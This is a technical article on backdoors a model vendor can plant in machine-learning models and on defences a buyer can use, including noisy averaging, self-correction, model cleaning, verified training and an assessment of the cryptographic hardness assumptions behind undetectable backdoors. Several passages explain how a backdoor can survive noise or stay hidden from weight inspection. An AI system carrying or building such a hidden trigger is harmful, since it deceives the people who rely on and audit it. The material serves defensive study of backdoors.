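The theorem also does not help Snoogle with backdoors that stay hidden from someone who reads the weights, because a random-features network in three copies would no longer look like the output of the agreed algorithm. It remains an open question whether such a backdoor can survive further training in some other way.

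### Averaging over noisy copies of the input

The bank can also leave the weights alone and average the model's scores over many noisy copies of each application x, the defence mentioned earlier in connection with robustness certificates. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse the average

h̃(x) = E[h(x + t)],

where t is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ and h gives scores between −1 and 1. By a standard inequality, about 1,060 noisy copies are enough to estimate h̃(x) to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, however many coordinates x has.

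For any two inputs, they prove that

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (3.84/σ) · ‖x − x′‖.

The average scores of two nearby inputs can't differ much because their noisy copies come from almost the same distribution. The published proof drops a term when it expands a squared length, but the bound is correct, and a direct calculation lowers the constant to 0.8. With σ = 10, for example, an application with an average score of −0.5 is still refused after any change shorter than about 6, no matter how Snoogle built h.

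Averaging also blurs legitimate distinctions between applications, which can reduce accuracy. To bound this loss, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the true function f*, which gives the correct score for each application, changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that inputs are uniformly distributed over some region. The average error of h̃ is then at most that of h plus 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of coordinates. The factor √d appears because a noise vector with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates has a length of about σ√d. A bank that doubts these assumptions can measure the accuracy of h̃ on held-out applications. The robustness bound holds whatever the measured accuracy.

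In the paper's worked example, L is d^(−3/4), h has an average error of ε, and σ is εd^(1/4). The error of h̃ is then at most 3ε, and for inputs of zeros and ones, the number of flips needed to move a score noticeably grows as √d. This gives very little protection at the size of the bank's model, where d = 12,800. With ε = 0.05, σ is about 0.53. Even with the sharper constant, the score is then guaranteed to move by less than 0.25 only for changes shorter than 0.17, but even a single flipped bit is a change of length 1. The random-features key for a model of this size has length 21, and the same guarantee for a change that long would need a σ of about 68. The bound on the added error would then be about 13, even though the error can never exceed 2.

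These are worst-case figures, and noise can break a fragile trigger much sooner. The checksum backdoor needs the right parity in each of 128 groups of 100 signs. If the bank flips each sign at random with probability 1%, a group keeps its parity about 57% of the time. All 128 groups do so with probability about 2 × 10⁻³², so the trigger almost never works on a noisy copy, even though about 99% of the signs are unchanged.

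If Snoogle knows what noise the bank will add, it can design the backdoor to withstand it. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an error-correcting code would make the signature backdoor less brittle. Snoogle can also use input changes much larger than σ, as long as nobody notices them. In the extreme case, noise strong enough to neutralise the backdoor would also make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

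Averaging also fails when an attack requires no change to the input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe a tax authority that buys a fraud-screening model from a vendor with a secret whitelist of people. The vendor can make the model give the wrong answer throughout a neighbourhood around each whitelisted person's file, so averaging over noisy copies of the file gives the wrong answer too. When inputs have many dimensions, such a neighbourhood can be far too small a share of all inputs to affect an accuracy test.

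### Self-correction

The whitelist works because every noisy copy stays close to the original file. If the bank could instead work out the answer for x from inputs spread over the whole population, Snoogle's choices near x would hardly matter. The bank can do this when the correct answers follow a known kind of rule, as in the earlier example of the faulty addition program.

In the simplest case, an input is a list of whole numbers modulo a prime p, and the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of them. Linearity means that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), modulo p. Let h be a suspect model that is wrong on 1% of inputs. To find f(x), the bank draws a uniformly random r and computes

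h(x + r) − h(r).

If f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 5x₂ modulo 101 and x = (10, 20), the correct answer is 29. If r is (70, 50), the bank asks about (80, 70) and (70, 50). The correct answers are 85 and 56, and their difference is 29.

Whatever x is, each query on its own is uniformly random, so it gets a wrong answer with probability 1%. The difference between the two answers is therefore wrong at most 2% of the time. A majority vote over three independent draws of r fails at most about 0.12% of the time, and over eleven draws less than once in 30 million. These bounds hold even if x is a trigger, because the bank almost never submits x itself. Snoogle can choose which 1% of inputs get wrong answers, but no choice makes the random queries hit them more often.

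### Linear and polynomial functions of real numbers

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this idea to functions of real numbers, where the simple method fails. Inputs come from a bounded region, so x + r may lie outside it, where nobody has tested the model. Even when x + r stays inside the region, its distribution depends on x, which Snoogle's customers choose.

Their solution uses two random points on a line through x. The bank draws the first point u uniformly from the region, which must be convex, and extends the line from x through u to the boundary. It then draws a second point u′ on the same line in such a way that u′ is also uniform over the region. A linear function is a straight line along this segment, so the bank can extrapolate from the two answers back to x. If u is at distance 0.9 from x and u′ at 0.8, the estimate is

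9h(u′) − 8h(u).

The correct density for u′ along a line of length t from x is d·r^(d−1)/t^d, where r is the distance from x and d is the dimension. In high dimensions, this puts almost all the weight near the boundary. If x were the centre of a ball in 100 dimensions and the bank instead picked u′ uniformly along the line, u′ would lie within half the radius of x with probability 1/2. That region holds only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the ball's volume, so Snoogle could corrupt all of it without anyone noticing.

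As a result, u and u′ are usually far from x and close to each other, so extrapolating from them multiplies the model's errors. The bank discards pairs that would multiply the errors too much, keeping at least one pair in eight on average, and takes the median of the remaining estimates. The theorem guarantees an answer within δ of the linear function at every input, except with negligible probability. The bank needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on d, whereas fitting a new linear model would take a number of labelled examples proportional to d.

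This requires the suspect model to be within δ/(20d) of the correct value on at least 99% of inputs, and the linear function must fit the correct values equally well. Suppose Snoogle also sells the bank a model that estimates a customer's income from the 12,800 figures. To be sure of answers within $100, the bank would need a model accurate to $0.0004. With 20 figures, the tolerance would be $0.25.

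Snoogle can still control the answer within the $100 margin. The bank can reduce this influence by adding a random offset between $0 and $1,000 to each answer and rounding down to a multiple of $1,000. Snoogle can then change the probability of any particular outcome by at most about ten percentage points, but the answer may be off by another $1,000.

A second method does better if the correct values differ from a linear function only by independent random noise. The bank compares the model's answers with some labelled examples, estimates the bias Snoogle introduced, and subtracts it. The corrected answers are right on average, so Snoogle can affect only their spread. Ignoring constants, this method multiplies errors by d^0.9 instead of d, or about 5,000 instead of 12,800 for the income model.

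For polynomials of degree k, the bank queries k + 1 points on a line through x and fits a curve. The suspect model may be badly wrong on less than 1/(20k) of inputs. On the rest, its errors must be smaller than the target error by a factor of about (dk²)^k, which is more than 700 million for a cubic in 100 variables, again ignoring constants. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that, in a closely related setting, this factor must grow as d raised to a power proportional to k. The number of examples needed to fit such a polynomial from scratch also grows this way, whereas correction needs no examples.

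### Cleaning a whole model

The methods above correct one answer at a time, but for some yes-or-no functions, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can produce a complete clean model. The inputs to these functions are uniformly random strings of +1s and −1s. Any function of such strings is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity multiplies together the entries in some set of positions. They call a function τ-heavy if every weight is either zero or at least τ in size. For example, a decision tree that checks at most three entries is 0.25-heavy.

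The bank uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to query the suspect model and efficiently list all the parities with large weights. If the suspect model and some τ-heavy function each have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)², their weights on each parity differ by at most τ/3. Each parity that the τ-heavy function uses therefore has a weight of at least 2τ/3 in the suspect model, and every other parity has a weight of at most τ/3. A cut-off at τ/2 gives the same list whatever Snoogle has done. The bank then discards the suspect model's weights and estimates new ones from its own labelled examples.

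Snoogle could influence the new model only through the list, and the list is the same for every sufficiently accurate model. The result is therefore within a negligible total variation distance of a model the bank could have produced without Snoogle's interference. This guarantee is stronger than the one for linear functions, where Snoogle keeps some influence within the margin of error.

Cleaning a model can also take much less computing than learning the function from random examples. Functions of degree log₂ d, which include decision trees of that depth, are 2/d-heavy, so cleaning takes polynomial time. The standard method for learning them from random examples takes about d^(log d) steps, or 2¹⁰⁰ for d = 1,024, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists. However, for a τ-heavy function with yes-or-no labels, the theorem requires the model to be wrong on at most a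 fraction (τ/12)² of inputs. This is one in 2,304 for the three-entry decision tree, and one in 38 million for d = 1,024 and degree 10.

### Why the true function has to be simple

All these methods need the model to be accurate on average, which the bank can check with labelled examples. They also need the correct answers to follow a suitable rule over a known distribution of inputs, which the bank usually has to assume. That assumption concerns the relationship between customers' records and their incomes, which Snoogle, the attacker, can't change even though it controls the model. The roles are reversed in the recognition game of Christiano and colleagues, where the attacker chooses the function and the trigger is picked at random.

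Some assumption of this kind is necessary if cleaning is to take less work than training. A suspect model is useful to the bank because, unlike random examples, it answers queries of the bank's choice. A theorem that Vitaly Feldman published in 2009 shows that such queries give essentially no advantage to a learner that must work for every possible distribution of inputs. The reason is that one can draw a large random sample and treat it as the entire population. Since all its labels are known, one can answer the learner's queries without a model, and a rule that fits a large enough sample will also fit the real population. Even if Snoogle's model were perfect, learning from its answers would therefore be no easier in general than learning from examples.

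The argument doesn't apply when inputs are uniformly distributed, because a sample is far from uniform over all possible inputs. But structure is still essential, because if the correct labels are independent random bits, the bank can only build a table of the answers it has seen.

Self-correction is promising for ordinary machine learning tasks, but it comes with no guarantee there. Loan applications, for example, are not uniformly distributed, and nobody knows whether creditworthiness follows a linear or low-degree rule. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that self-correction could lead to effective defences.

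### Correcting an answer or flagging an input

A bank with a reliable corrector could also use it to recognise triggers. For each application, it would compare the model's direct answer with the corrected one and flag any disagreement. In the example with numbers modulo p, the corrected answer is almost certainly right, so a disagreement almost certainly means the model is wrong about that input. The input may still not contain a trigger, since the model is wrong on 1% of inputs anyway.

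Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study when correcting a model's errors and detecting them are equally hard. In their game, a trainer produces a model and sends it to an attacker, who returns an input. A defender using detection must flag the input if the model answers it incorrectly. A defender using mitigation must either flag the input or give its own correct answer. Both kinds of defender may flag ordinary inputs only rarely. The trainer may use many labelled examples, while the attacker and the defender normally get far fewer.

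For classification, where every input has exactly one correct label, a detector provably exists if and only if a mitigator does. A detector can be turned into a mitigator that returns the model's answer whenever the detector raises no flag. A mitigator can be turned into a detector that flags an input whenever the mitigator flags it or gives a different answer from the model's. Both conversions leave the number of examples unchanged, keep the running time practical, and place no limit on how far the attacker may move an input.

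The second conversion fails for models that generate text, because a question can have many good answers. Two competent models will rarely write the same one, so a detector that looked for disagreement would flag almost everything. Gluch and Goldwasser construct an artificial task for which mitigation is possible and detection is not:

1. Inputs have levels of difficulty, and answering an input at level k takes about k training examples.
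2. A correct answer to an input at level k is itself an input, at level k + √k or higher.
3. An attacker can therefore feed a model's answers back into it until it reaches an input that is too hard for it. For a model trained on 10,000 examples, this takes at most about 200 rounds.
4. A defender who draws on the order of √K fresh examples, where K is the number used in training, can answer the harder input. For K = 10,000, √K is 100.

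Encryption hides an input's difficulty from the defender, but a model can still compute an answer. No detector can succeed against an attacker who uses only a constant number of examples, even if the detector uses a number polynomial in K. The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist: strongly unforgeable signatures, short publicly checkable zero-knowledge proofs, and encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. The fresh examples could also be drawn in advance, as long as the trainer leaves them out of the model and hides them from the attacker.

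The result assumes an honest trainer, so it doesn't apply directly to Snoogle. Gluch and Goldwasser note that it is unclear whether the two defences are still equivalent for classification when the trainer is malicious. But their example shows that, for generated text, a bank may be able to answer dangerous inputs safely even if it can't screen them out.

### Verified training and honest coins

The bank could control how Snoogle trains the model instead of repairing it afterwards, by demanding the cryptographic proof of correct training mentioned earlier. Checking the proof takes much less computation than training the model, and if Snoogle deviates from the agreed program, the bank rejects its proof with high probability. This would rule out the signature backdoor, since the agreed training algorithm doesn't add a routine for verifying signatures.

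To rule out the random-features backdoor as well, the bank also needs a guarantee that the random coins are honest. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to get one:

- The bank supplies the coins as part of the input to the computation.
- Snoogle proves that it sampled the coins correctly.
- Several servers, at least one of them honest, generate the coins together.

Supplying the coins is the simplest option if the bank has a random number generator it trusts.

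The third option uses a coin-flipping protocol, an idea Manuel Blum introduced in 1981. In a two-party version, Snoogle first chooses a random string *a* and sends the bank a commitment to it, which hides *a* from the bank and prevents Snoogle from changing it later. The bank replies with a random string *b*. Snoogle then opens the commitment to reveal *a*, and both add the strings bit by bit modulo 2 to get the coins. The coins are random if at least one string is random and independent of the other. Without the commitment, Snoogle could wait for *b* and then choose *a* to produce the coins it wanted. The bank also has to treat a refusal to open the commitment as cheating, or Snoogle could restart the protocol whenever it disliked the outcome.

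If the random coins are honest and the proof is valid, the bank receives the kind of model that honest training produces. This closes two of the channels in Kaneko's classification, the random coins and direct changes to the weights. The proof has to refer to the weights that Snoogle delivers, and the bank still has to trust the training data. This method also doesn't remove adversarial examples that honest training creates.

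Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training alone, although Goldwasser and colleagues hope the technology will mature. The method suits a bank that already knows which algorithm and data it wants and needs only Snoogle's computers. But many customers also pay for expertise and expect the vendor to choose the architecture, data and training method, which leaves no agreed program for Snoogle to prove it followed. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this limitation more serious and leave it to future work.

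## How far the hardness assumptions can be trusted

If somebody breaks the cryptography behind the backdoor, this could help a bank that can't check how Snoogle trained its model, but how much depends on the construction.

| Construction | Unproven assumption | What Snoogle could lose if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | None | Nothing |
| Digital signature | One-way functions exist | Control over who can make triggers |
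| Random Fourier features | CLWE is hard, which follows if lattice problems are hard in the worst case | Concealment from people who read the weights |
| Colliding pairs | Lattice problems are hard in the worst case | Its exclusive ability to find such pairs, but not concealment |
| Sparse direction in ReLU or pretrained networks | Sparse PCA is hard, which the planted clique conjecture supports | Concealment from people who read the weights |
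| Obfuscated model | iO and one-way functions exist | Concealment from people who read the weights |

One-way functions are the safest assumption here, because nearly all other cryptographic assumptions imply that they exist. If they didn't exist, anyone who found the verification key in the weights could forge signatures. Snoogle could still use the checksum, which is just as hard to find by querying the model. But its customers could then copy triggers.

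A fast lattice algorithm would affect the two lattice-based backdoors differently. The bank can store the weights of a random-features model and run the algorithm on them whenever it is found, even in 2040, so Snoogle's secret is safe only until then. The colliding-pairs backdoor would stay hidden, but the algorithm could expose honest embedding models to the same attack, because their matrices also map many sign vectors close to zero.

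Obfuscation depends on the longest list of assumptions. Jain, Lin and Sahai based their 2020 construction of iO on four:

- LWE is hard.
- Learning parity with noise is hard. This problem resembles LWE, but most of the equations are exactly right and a few are completely wrong. Their version works modulo a large prime.
- Some pseudorandom generators are local, meaning that each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed.
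- A certain problem about pairings, which are special maps on elliptic curves, is hard.

Jain, Lin and Sahai later built indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) without assuming that learning with errors (LWE) is hard, but their construction still relies on a pairing assumption. A large quantum computer could break that assumption with Shor's algorithm, so this version of iO would not hide a backdoor from an examiner with such a computer. Lattice assumptions such as LWE are meant to hold against quantum computers.

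### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the most prominent assumption refuted that year, with a faster algorithm for 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula whose clauses contain three variables each. The hypothesis was that solving it for n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0.

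None of the backdoor theorems relies on this hypothesis. They need certain problems to take more than polynomial time, and an algorithm that runs in time 2^(n/log n), for example, is faster than 2^(cn) for every fixed c > 0 but still not polynomial.

The refutation is more relevant to the very short signatures that Garg and colleagues obtained in 2019 by assuming one-way functions that take exponential time to invert. That assumption now looks less safe, but Snoogle could use a weaker one if it made the signatures slightly longer. For example, if forging a k-bit signature takes 2^√k steps, forging one of (log₂ n)⁴ bits still takes n^(log₂ n) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial.

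### Structured and unstructured lattices

Some lattice problems have also become easier to solve, and most of the progress has been on lattices with extra algebraic structure. In ordinary LWE, the public data include a table of independent random numbers. Structured versions generate the whole table from a few of them. If the first column of a small table is (a, b, c, d), the next might be (−d, a, b, c), and so on. A table with 1,000 rows and columns can then be generated from 1,000 random numbers instead of a million. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that this structure makes implementations more efficient and that the most practical attacks ignore it.

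The standards ML-KEM (for exchanging encryption keys) and ML-DSA (for signatures) use tables made of several such blocks. The corresponding lattices are called module lattices. The size of each block is the degree n, and the number of blocks along a side is roughly the rank k.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis led to attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) mentions them in a footnote to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). To use a 3-SAT algorithm on a lattice problem, one has to write out the arithmetic as a formula, and structure probably helps by keeping that formula short. A slightly subexponential algorithm gains nothing if the formula is a thousand times longer than the secret. For a secret of 1,000 numbers, an unstructured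 problem involves about a million multiplications, while a structured one needs only around 10,000 with the fast Fourier transform.

A separate attack also covers some unstructured problems. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (Gao, Han and Hu, 2026) proves that an ordinary computer can recover the secret in about 2^(n/(2 ln ln n)) steps for growing versions of several schemes, including the unstructured FrodoKEM. The method guesses the secret one number at a time. A wrong guess changes the squared length of an error vector by a known amount, and one very large list of random vectors is enough to test the guesses for every position.

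This improves only slightly on exponential time, since ln ln n is 1.9 for n = 1,000 and 2.6 for n = 1,000,000. Gao and colleagues say their results do not show any loss of security at the sizes in use. Their algorithms also require the secret numbers and the errors to be very small, whereas the theorem that links LWE to worst-case lattice problems applies to larger errors, of at least about √n.

### A quantum algorithm for module lattices

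On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices. According to CIRG, its running time is

n^(poly(k) · log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank this is n^(O(log n)), which is called quasi-polynomial. It eventually exceeds every polynomial but is far smaller than an exponential. Strictly speaking, the algorithm is consistent with the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm solves these problems. But it is much faster than cryptographers had thought possible for large n.

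The algorithm is far too slow to be practical at the sizes in use. If the exponent were exactly log₂ n, a degree of 256 would require 2⁶⁴ steps. A constant factor of 16 in the exponent would raise this to 2¹⁰²⁴. CIRG estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which is much more than the older attacks need.

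The standards also scale in a way that doesn't favour the algorithm, whose advantage appears as the degree increases. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and raise the rank to get more security. Before the paper came out, the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that structured lattice problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a later update in which Aaronson noted that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that part. Tsai also quotes a Reuters report that Anthropic had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards.

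Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or otherwise, and some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for their security. CIRG calls this meaningful evidence in their favour. A failed search is stronger evidence when the same researchers succeeded on a related problem. How much stronger depends on how hard they tried, and CIRG urges AI labs to report which attacks they attempted and how much effort they spent.

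CLWE has no algebraic structure. Its Gaussian vectors are drawn independently, and Bruna and colleagues' theorem starts from an arbitrary lattice. An algorithm that works only on module lattices doesn't solve the worst-case problem, so it doesn't refute their assumption. The Gaussian matrices used for the colliding pairs have no algebraic structure either.

Snoogle has no reason to add structure to the problem. Aaronson asked years ago why the standards didn't accept larger keys in exchange for problems that were less likely to have a clever solution. Smaller keys are useful for a web browser, but an honest random-features network already contains a full table of independent Gaussian numbers. If Snoogle generated the table from a few of them, it would gain nothing and would reveal the backdoor.

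Structure can help hide a secret. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that some number-theoretic constructions, unlike their own matrices, are so symmetric that every instance has exactly the same number of solutions, which makes a planted instance perfectly indistinguishable from an honest one.

The signature backdoor is more exposed to the new algorithm if Snoogle uses Dilithium2, an early version of ML-DSA. But the backdoor works with any secure signature scheme, so Snoogle could switch to one based on hash functions, though the signatures would be longer.

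A real break of unstructured lattices would be much more serious for the lattice-based backdoors. In August 2026, Daniel Simon claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for general lattice problems. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry refuted the claim on 15 August. They proved that the algorithm cannot solve the dihedral coset problem, the quantum problem it was meant to solve. It discards too much of the information it has measured, and a better analysis of the same algorithm would not fix this.

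### How HAWK failed

HAWK, a candidate in a NIST competition for new signature schemes, shows how structure can weaken a scheme that experts have already examined. It relies on the lattice isomorphism problem, in which someone rotates a known lattice and publishes a description of the result, and an attacker has to find the rotation. The known lattice can be as simple as the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates.

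A lattice can have symmetries, which are rotations or reflections that map it onto itself. Earlier work had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a suitable symmetry of HAWK's rotated lattice could attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether finding one was feasible. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported on 28 July that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found one. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without finding this attack. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing.

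*Beyond LWE* (2026) traces the attack to the algebraic structure of the number system HAWK uses. For HAWK with parameter n, the attack reduces recovering the key to finding a shortest vector in a lattice of dimension n/2 + 1. The table shows the estimated computation needed to recover a key.

| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

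The attack recovered a HAWK-256 key in hours on a single server. It still takes exponential time, so doubling the key size would restore the old security level, but compact keys were a large part of HAWK's appeal. Anthropic says the attack is specific to HAWK and doesn't affect lattice cryptography in general. The lattice isomorphism problem may therefore still be hard for lattices without HAWK's structure.

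A scheme can also fail when its assumption is sound. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026), AI agents searched for flaws in published cryptography and broke eight constructions. One was a commitment that was supposed to fix a single message but could be opened to any message. Every failure was "one level above the assumption it rests on". Backdoor proofs need checking at this level too. For example, the 2022 ReLU construction needs a stricter condition on its hidden direction than its paper states, whether or not sparse PCA is hard.

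### Planted clique

No one refuted the planted clique conjecture in 2026, but algorithms improved for cliques larger than those it covers. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) studies cliques of size λ√N in a graph with N vertices, where λ is a constant. The best earlier nearly linear-time method worked only when λ was at least 0.61. The paper's algorithms count small patterns of edges that a clique makes more common, and they work down to λ = 0.33 in about N^2.37 steps.

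Seed sets let the algorithm find cliques that are a smaller fraction of √N, where N is the number of points in the graph. The algorithm picks s points and keeps only those linked to all of them. If the seeds belong to the clique, every other clique member stays, but only about one in 2ˢ of the points outside the clique does. The clique's size relative to the square root of the graph's size therefore grows by a factor of about 2^(s/2). A random set of s points lies inside the clique with probability roughly N^(−s/2), so the algorithm has to try about N^(s/2) sets.

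For cliques of size λ√N with λ fixed, a fixed number of seeds is enough and the running time is polynomial. As λ shrinks, the exponent of N in the running time grows roughly as log₂(1/λ). For cliques of size N^0.4, λ is N^(−0.1), so the exponent grows with log N and the running time is no longer polynomial. Kunisky and Mao report that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for cliques that grow more slowly than √N. Lower bounds for several restricted classes of algorithms also support the conjecture that none exists.

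For planted clique, a polynomial-time algorithm can beat the usual detection limit by any constant factor, given more time. If the same holds for sparse PCA, Snoogle can't safely hide a sparse direction by keeping its signal just below what today's fastest methods detect. It would have to make the signal much weaker, which would make the backdoor less effective.

Even if the planted clique conjecture is true, it can't show that a detector needs more than quasi-polynomial time. Trying every seed set of about 2 log₂ N vertices finds the clique in N^(O(log N)) steps, and a reduction from planted clique can't prove that sparse PCA is harder than planted clique itself. By contrast, the best known algorithms for problems on general lattices take close to exponential time.

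### Weaknesses that remain secret

Cryptographers trust an assumption mainly because many people have publicly tried and failed to break it. This evidence is less complete when some of the strongest results are secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

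The statement doesn't name the affected schemes. It says that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. It also supports a faster move to the new standards, whose mathematics does not share the weaknesses. The affected schemes are therefore probably among those the new standards will replace, which rely on factoring or elliptic curves.

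If elliptic curves are affected, the signature scheme Ed25519 and the pairings that Jain, Lin and Sahai use for obfuscation could be at risk. Snoogle can easily choose another signature scheme, but replacing the pairings would be harder because lattice-based alternatives such as Diamond iO depend on newer assumptions that have had less scrutiny.

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic primitive and that nobody expected them to. That expectation now looks doubtful, although nothing in the December statement suggests a threat to the unstructured lattice problems used in Bogdanov and colleagues' construction.

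### One auditor and one model

The bank has one model with layers of fixed width, and the asymptotic theorems give no numerical bound for it. Even a problem that takes more than polynomial time may be easy at that size.

A planted clique can be easy to find even when exhaustive search is infeasible. In a graph with 1,000 points, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible seed sets of 20 points, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10²⁵ years. But the nearly linear-time method only needs a clique of about 0.61 × √1,000, or 19 points. Natural cliques can already be almost this large, so there are hardly any sizes at which a planted clique would be detectable in principle but too small for a fast algorithm to find.

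For 10,000 points, the natural limit is about 27, and the newer algorithm of Kunisky and Mao needs about 33 and takes roughly 3 × 10⁹ steps. These formulas are accurate only for large graphs and leave out constant factors, so they don't give real running times. But they suggest that the conjecture barely hinders an auditor when the graph is about as large as a network layer. At this size, any real difficulty has to come from sparse PCA itself.

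The proof for the random-features backdoor has a similar problem. In the bank's example, the key changes 113 figures, so the proof relies on lattice problems in 113 dimensions. The attack on HAWK-256 involved a shortest-vector problem in 129 dimensions, which took hours to solve. The reduction that avoids quantum computing gives an even weaker guarantee, because it relies on lattices in only about √113, or 11, dimensions.

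The bank may still be unable to find the backdoor. The auditor would have to turn an algorithm for the lattice problem into a detector, and also work out which 113 of the 12,800 figures contain the hidden layers. But at this size the proof gives Snoogle no assurance that detection is hard. Snoogle could use a key with 1,000 non-zero entries, but it would then have to change 1,000 figures in each application, and the key's length would be about 63 instead of 21.

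Bogdanov and colleagues measure the hardness of finding colliding pairs in terms of m, the number of outputs of the first layer, and allow the number of inputs to be any polynomial in m. In the example with 10,000 inputs, m is only 100, which weakens the claim that outsiders cannot match what the key holder can do.

Reductions also weaken the security guarantee at fixed sizes. Suppose the underlying lattice problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps, and the reduction turns a detector into a lattice algorithm that runs k⁶ times as long. For k = 1,000, that is 10¹⁸ times as long, or about 2⁶⁰. The proof then guarantees only that a detector takes more than 2²⁰ steps, which a laptop can run in a fraction of a second. The actual detection problem could be far harder, but a useful estimate would require working out directly how many steps the best attacks on it take, as cryptographers do for ML-KEM.

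The signature backdoor is the easiest to assess in this way, because Snoogle can choose the length of its key without changing the width of any layer. The best published attacks on ordinary computers take around 2¹²⁸ steps to forge an Ed25519 signature, regardless of the size of the bank's model.
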